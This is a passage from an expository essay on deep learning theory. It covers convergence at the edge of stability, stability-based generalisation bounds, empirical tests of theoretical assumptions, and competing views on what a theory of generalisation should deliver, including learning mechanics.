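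MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proved rates for cases in which steady decrease may never return. Their main example multiplies several weights together to match one target number. With two weights a and b and a target of 1, every pair with a·b = 1 is a solution. The curvature at a solution is a² + b², which is smallest, at 2, when both weights are 1. The critical step size is therefore 1. For starting points near the solutions, there are three cases:

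- Somewhat below 1, the swings die out and the weights converge quickly, but not to the flattest solution.
- At exactly 1, the weights approach the flattest solution slowly and never stop swinging.
- Slightly above 1, they end up jumping forever between two points on either side of it.

*Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) also studies a loss l that depends on the product of two weights. If 3(l‴)² − l″·l⁗ is positive at the minimum, gradient descent can start where the curvature is slightly above 2/η and still converge, usually to a point where it is slightly below 2/η. Binary cross-entropy meets this condition when its minimum is at a finite score, which requires labels that are not completely certain.

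If the labels are known with certainty and a linear classifier can separate the classes, cross-entropy has no minimum. In November 2026, Tarmoun and colleagues proved how fast the weights themselves move in this case, in both the unstable and the stable phase, for linear classifiers on symmetric data. Large steps can leave the classifier pointing away from its eventual direction throughout any realistic training run.

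These results concern gradient descent without mini-batches. With SGD, the loss can also rise because a batch is unrepresentative. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) separates this noise from the swings that curvature causes, but it describes stability in terms of the loss and doesn't explain what happens to the curvature. No one has yet proved convergence for an ordinary deep network trained by SGD at ordinary step sizes.

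### Stability bounds and the step size

Step size also limits a well-known type of generalisation bound. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bases its bound on uniform stability, which requires that replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most ε, averaged over the randomness of training. The expected gap between training and test loss is then also at most ε, because a training example that is replaced with a fresh one becomes a test example.

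The bound on ε comes from comparing two runs of SGD that have the same starting weights and random choices, but whose data sets differ in one example. Each step uses one example, so the chance of picking the one that differs is 1/n per step, and the runs are identical until that happens. Each pick of that example adds at most 2ηL to the distance between the two sets of weights, where L is the steepest possible slope. Steps on the shared examples can multiply that distance by up to 1 + ηβ, where β is the largest possible curvature.

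If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the step size is at most 2/β, the shared steps do not stretch the distance, and the gap is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes. Neural network losses are not convex, so the stretching factor remains. When ηβ is 2, as it would be at the edge of stability, the factor is 3 per step, and ten steps could multiply the distance by about 59,000.

The theorem for non-convex losses keeps this under control by requiring the step size to shrink. At step t it can be at most c/t, for some constant c. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then after T steps, with s = β·c,

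gap ≤ (1 + 1/s)/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(s+1)) · T^(s/(s+1))

We can estimate this bound for the VGG network. When trained with tiny steps, it classified 99 per cent of its training pictures correctly once the step sizes added up to 14.91. Over 60 passes through 50,000 pictures, or three million steps, the sizes c/t add up to about 15.5c, so c must be about 0.96 to reach that total. The curvature reached 2,227.6, so s is at least 2,100. The bound on the gap is then about T/n, or 60, but the gap cannot exceed 1.

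A smaller c improves the bound but stops the network from learning. If s and 2cL² are both 1, the bound is 0.07, but the step sizes add up to only 0.007, about 1/2000 of what the network needed. These figures are rough because SGD would not follow the same path as training with tiny steps.

Hardt and colleagues used constant step sizes in their own CIFAR-10 experiments, so their non-convex theorem doesn't cover those experiments. They found that the distance between the two sets of weights grew more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and concluded that their bounds are pessimistic. The experiments do support the underlying idea, because this distance and the generalisation gap often rose together, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap.

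The random-label experiment shows another weakness of the bound, which depends on the labels only through the number of steps. If random labels take three times as many steps to fit as the true labels and produce a gap of 90 points, a valid bound of this form must be at least 30 points for the true labels, whatever their real gap is.

For full-batch gradient descent on non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability, because every step uses the one example that differs between the two training sets being compared. They also left open whether momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, makes training less stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses this question.

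### Four assumptions tested on real networks

Theorists also make assumptions about which solutions exist and which ones generalise. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four of these assumptions, mainly on CIFAR-10.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Networks have no bad local minima | False, but ordinary training avoids them |
| Smaller weights generalise better | Not supported |
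| The tangent kernel changes less as networks get wider | Held for simple networks, reversed for WideResNets |
| Weight tables of low rank generalise better | Not supported |

A local minimum is a point from which every small move raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. Goldblum and colleagues proved that a fully connected ReLU network has local minima where it does no better than a linear classifier. They did this by making the constants added inside the network so large that no unit switches off on the training data, which makes the network linear on that data. When they started training near such a point, the loss ended at 1.57. With a standard start, the same network reached a loss of 0.006.

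The curvature at the bad minimum was about 114,000, compared with 24 at the good one. By the step-size condition, full-batch gradient descent could settle at the bad minimum only with a step size below 0.00002. This may partly explain why ordinary training does not reach such minima, although the network that started at the bad minimum did not leave it.

To test the second assumption, they replaced weight decay with a penalty that pulls the total size of the weights towards a fixed value well above zero. A ResNet-18 classified 94.9 per cent of test pictures correctly with the new penalty, 94.1 per cent with weight decay and 93.5 per cent with neither. The size of the weights means little in a network with normalisation layers, so a network without them gives a fairer test. There, the new penalty beat weight decay by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. These results cast doubt on the idea that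 small weights are better, but they don't show that large weights are better.

For the third assumption, they compared the neural tangent kernel before and after training on 25 images. Its overall scale changed greatly, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so they measured the correlation between the two versions. In wide fully connected and simple convolutional networks, the correlation was mostly high, as the theory predicts. In WideResNets, it fell as the width grew. Without either the normalisation layers or the skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers, the correlation stayed roughly constant.

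The rank of a weight table is the number of independent directions it uses, and some generalisation bounds are smaller when the rank is low. Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and got a test accuracy of 94.4 per cent when they pushed it towards low rank, 93.7 per cent when they pushed it towards high rank, and 94.7 per cent when they did neither. When they trained the network to resist adversarial examples, the figures were 78.3 per cent for low rank, 80.0 per cent for high rank and 79.4 per cent for neither. They concluded that rank plays little or no role in how well such networks perform.

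## Which test should count most when they conflict?

A result about training can pass one test and fail another, so anyone who relies on it has to decide which failures matter. Two groups of researchers have made overlapping lists of what a theory of generalisation should do, but neither group ranked its requirements.

### Two lists of demands

Valle-Pérez and Louis set out seven desiderata for any method that predicts test error:

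1. **Data complexity.** The prediction should be higher for harder data. It should be higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and higher again if someone corrupts the labels.
2. **Training set size.** It should fall along the same curve as the real error when n grows.
3. **Architecture.** It should reflect real differences between designs, and should hardly react to extra parameters once a network is large.
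4. **Optimiser.** It should reflect differences that come from the training algorithm, batch size, learning rate or regularisation.
5. **Closeness.** It should be below 100 per cent and as near the real error as possible.
6. **Computability.** Someone should be able to calculate it in reasonable time.
7. **Rigour.** A theorem should guarantee it, under assumptions that hold where people use it.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) also gives seven criteria. Chatterjee and Zielinski took one from the random-label experiment and three from Nagarajan and Kolter's list, and added three. They think a tight guarantee for practical networks is "out of reach at present", so all their criteria are qualitative.

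| Demand | Valle-Pérez and Louis | Chatterjee and Zielinski |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish true labels from random ones | Yes | Yes |
| Improve with more data | Yes | Yes |
| Reflect the architecture | Yes | Yes, for width and depth |
| Apply to the network as trained | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Reflect the optimiser | Yes | No |
| Be close to the real error, computable and rigorous | Yes | No |
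| Cover early stopping as well as full training | No | Yes |
| Work with or without mini-batches | No | Yes |
| Cover many kinds of network and task | No | Yes |

Chatterjee and Zielinski want a single explanation of generalisation that covers every stage of training, including early stopping, where training ends before the loss stops falling. At the start, a network with random weights has an average generalisation gap of zero because it has not yet used the data. The popular idea that networks generalise because SGD finds flat minima does not meet this requirement, since it concerns only the end of training.

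The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It guarantees a small gap between training and test error after few steps. Chatterjee and Zielinski take this to its limit with the slogan "Train in no time, generalize perfectly!", since an untrained network has no gap but does no better than guessing.

Their requirement about mini-batches reflects evidence that networks generalise well without the noise that mini-batches add. The requirement of breadth counts against margin-based explanations, because they don't carry over naturally from classification to regression.

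Valle-Pérez and Louis judged that their own marginal-likelihood bound meets the first three desiderata and the fifth. They called the evidence on computability and rigour promising, and said that differences between optimisers were beyond the bound's scope. Chatterjee and Zielinski believe their own theory meets all seven of their criteria, although they say the one on architecture needs more work.

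One theory is that gradient descent generalises when different training examples pull the weights in similar directions, a property called coherence. A linear model with six weights and four training examples illustrates this. Each example has a feature of its own, and all four share the sixth feature. Giving each private feature a weight of 1 fits the data perfectly, and so does giving the shared feature a weight of 1.

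Gradient descent from zero updates the shared weight using all four examples and each private weight using only one, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. Training ends with a shared weight of 0.8 and private weights of 0.2. For a fifth example, which has the shared feature and a new private one, the model predicts 0.8 of the correct value. If we remove the shared feature, as in random data, the private weights rise to 1 and the model still fits the training data perfectly, but it predicts zero for the fifth example.

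Coherence passes the random-label test in this model, but the result is less clear in real networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that coherence measured over the whole of AlexNet can also be high on random labels. They think this happens when a few layers memorise the examples and the other layers treat them all alike.

### Demands that pull apart

A loose bound can have the right trend. The bound that Neyshabur and colleagues built from each unit's capacity and impact kept shrinking as networks grew to 100 million parameters, as the test error did, but it was vacuous at every size.

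A bound can be tight without predicting how the gap between training and test error varies from one network to another. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that there are only finitely many ResNet-50 networks if a computer stores each weight in 32 bits. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so a bound based on counting networks has a penalty of about 1,490 percentage points on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. With 2.8 trillion images, the penalty would be only one point, but it would be the same for every ResNet-50, regardless of what the images showed or how the network was trained. The bound would therefore not explain why ResNet-50 does well with the data that people actually have.

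An accurate formula can lack a proof. One example is the neural feature ansatz, which Simon and colleagues describe as heuristic and inexact but often strikingly accurate. It predicts that the first layer of a trained network amplifies the input directions in which a small change affects the output most, averaged over inputs. If the output depends only on the difference between two pixels, for instance, the first layer should amplify that difference and ignore everything else. Theorists can only partly explain why the formula works.

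The μP scaling is a more useful example. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so people have to search for it again at each size. With μP, it stays nearly constant, so they can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. The theory behind μP concerns the limit of infinite width, so it does not fully explain why the method works at ordinary widths, which depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as networks widen.

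### What each use requires

Valle-Pérez and Louis say that the right trade-off depends on the application. A rigorous proof may matter most for theoretical insight, and a bound that is quick to compute may matter most for practical work. Someone searching for a good architecture needs a bound that predicts how error varies between architectures (the third desideratum), while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs one that predicts how error changes with training set size (the second).

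| Purpose | Failures that disqualify a result | Failures that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying one model | It is unproved or false, does not cover this network and its data, or exceeds the acceptable error | Wrong trends |
| Explaining why training works | It misses large differences in real error, changes when the network's answers do not, or assumes conditions that real training violates | Slow calculation, moderate looseness |
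| Choosing between designs | It ranks the candidates wrongly, or costs more than training and testing them | Lack of proof, a vacuous value |

Suppose a hospital will accept a classifier only if its error is below 10 per cent. A vacuous bound is useless here, even if it tracks the real error perfectly across many networks. A formula without a proof is also useless unless someone checks it on fresh labelled examples, and those examples could certify the classifier without the formula. Zhao points out that classical generalisation theory does not address shifts in the data or adversarial examples, so the guarantee would no longer hold if a new scanner produced different images.

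An explanation has to identify something that makes a difference. That rules out any measure that changes when we merely rescale a network, as well as lazy training as the reason WideResNets train well. Looseness is a less serious fault, because a vacuous bound with the right trends can still suggest a property worth testing by experiment.

When we choose between designs, only the order of their bounds matters. If two designs have real errors of 5 and 6 per cent, vacuous bounds of 6,000 and 7,000 per cent lead us to the better design, while bounds of 40 and 30 per cent, though valid and non-vacuous, lead us to the worse one.

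Most generalisation measures need the trained weights, which limits their use for choosing training settings. Once a network is trained, measuring its error on held-out examples usually takes less work and is more reliable than using any of these measures. A measure saves work only if labels are scarce or we can calculate it before the full training run. The marginal-likelihood bound needs no training, but it cannot help us choose the width or optimiser. μP helps us choose the learning rate because the search takes place on small networks.

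Decisions about collecting more data depend on how fast error falls with the number of training examples, n. If a network's error falls like n^−0.1, doubling the data removes about 7 per cent of the mistakes. Someone relying on a bound that always shrinks like n^−0.5 would expect to remove 29 per cent, and could end up paying for data that hardly help.

### Did two papers end the search for explanatory bounds?

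In 2026 several researchers argued about what a theory of deep learning should deliver. In the LessWrong post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, Lawrence Chan (2026) argued that two papers had wrecked the programme of using statistical learning theory to derive bounds that would explain how networks trained by SGD behave in practice.

According to Chan, the random-label experiment ruled out bounds that ignore the trained weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 paper then ruled out the norm-based bounds that researchers had proposed in response.

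Chan also offers a milder reading, in which the 2019 paper narrowed the range of possible explanations. A successful explanation would have to depend much more closely on the data and the algorithm, and could not be a worst-case guarantee over a whole class of functions. He adds that nobody has produced such a result.

The evidence fits the milder reading better. Nagarajan and Kolter claimed only to "cast doubt" on whether uniform convergence could give a complete picture. The bounds they measured grew with the amount of data only in some settings, and their proof concerns constructed examples. Even the milder reading is slightly too strong, because Koehler and colleagues used a worst-case guarantee over all functions that fit the data exactly to explain why the smallest-weight fit succeeds in linear regression. Chan mentions that some one-sided bounds escape the argument but says they have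 had little practical success, which is fair because no one has extended the regression result to deep networks.

In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan still called the two papers "genuinely damning" for the older PAC-Bayes and uniform-convergence approaches. That goes too far for PAC-Bayes bounds, which pass the random-label test. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument affects them only when someone converts them into a guarantee for a single fixed network. PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore still give guarantees for noisy networks, but they don't explain why training finds networks that tolerate noise.

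### Do existing bounds already suffice?

A commenter on Chan's post recommended Wilson's paper as an answer. Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds already explain benign overfitting, double descent and the success of over-parameterised networks.

He also concludes from them that we should use a very flexible model with a preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias, instead of forbidding complex ones. On three regression problems with varying amounts of data, he fitted a degree-2 polynomial, a degree-15 polynomial, and a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that increased for higher powers. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better at every data size, as the countable-hypothesis bound would lead us to expect.

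Wilson's argument refutes the claim that large networks contradict learning theory, but it is an incomplete explanation of training because the bounds do not show why training finds compressible networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski make the same objection to PAC-Bayes bounds based on flat minima, which rely on the observation that SGD prefers such minima without explaining it. Simon and colleagues find the compression view insightful but want to know how the architecture and training process produce the compression.

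Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he counts feature learning among the things that set it apart from other methods. His design advice is too general to settle most practical choices, since two competing transformers may both be flexible and prefer simple solutions.

### Should every new measure face an audit?

Zhang and Louis accept that generalisation measures can be useful, but they want researchers to test them routinely for fragility, much as they report error bars. Anyone who proposes a measure would make three checks:

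- Vary the optimiser and learning rate, and report any large change in the measure while the test error stays constant.
- Check that the measure ranks data sets by difficulty or follows the share of corrupted labels.
- Check that it does not keep drifting after the training error reaches zero.

The check on data difficulty is essential, because a constant measure would pass the other two checks. The check for drift is too strict, because test error can keep changing after a network has fitted its training data, as in double descent during a single run, and a good measure should then change too. A better rule would let the measure drift only when the test error or the network's answers change.

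The audit suits measures that are meant to explain generalisation, but it is the wrong standard for a certificate. A valid bound that is 12 per cent with one optimiser and 30 per cent with another is fragile, but both guarantees are true. Zhang and Louis also want the field to move from tightening worst-case bounds to developing measures that ignore irrelevant changes of scale. Such measures would help explain generalisation, but people who need guarantees would still need tighter bounds.

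### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want a different type of theory, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. It would describe the training process and predict measurable averages, such as the loss or the curvature, instead of bounding the worst case. They list seven desiderata for the theory: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "mathematical" they mean that it should make precise quantitative statements, and none of the seven requires a proof that a prediction will hold.

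*thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic post by a researcher in the area, defends this choice. It argues that machine learning theory has put too little emphasis on models that rest on deep principles and match real data but don't meet a mathematician's standard of proof.

"Humble" means that theorists should state where their theory stops working. Simon and colleagues expect theirs to fail in many small or artificial cases, so a contrived example like the linear classifier with a million noisy inputs would not refute it, although it does refute a theorem stated for every case. This is reasonable if theorists state the limits in advance. If they set the limits after each failure, no experiment could count against the theory.

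Average-case predictions also cannot meet all of the group's own goals. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work. A prediction that is accurate for typical networks might help people decide what to monitor, but it could not certify that a particular network is safe.

Chan reviewed their paper in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) and found a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. He wrote that researchers had mostly used learning mechanics to explain phenomena they already knew about. He called μP the notable exception, but added that researchers can also find it by experiment or derive it from simple toy models. These simpler methods don't make μP less useful, but they weaken the evidence that people needed the elaborate theory to find it.

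In his later post, Chan gave the theory more credit. He had thought of μP as the work of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang, but then learned how much Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through very wide random networks. He concluded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed. He also said that this work does not address the puzzles raised by the two papers, so he changed his mind about the value of theory for designing networks but not about generalisation bounds.

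Predicting scaling laws would be a harder test of learning mechanics. The test loss of large models falls as a power law in the amount of data, parameters and computation, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. *thoughts on learning mechanics* argues that a correct prediction would suggest that theorists have the right concepts, because the exponents depend on the data, architecture and training algorithm together.

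A theory could still match one exponent by luck, so predicting how the exponent changes across data sets would be more convincing. The marginal-likelihood bound predicts these changes to some extent for image classifiers without describing training, which suggests that the exponent on these tasks depends mostly on the data and the architecture.
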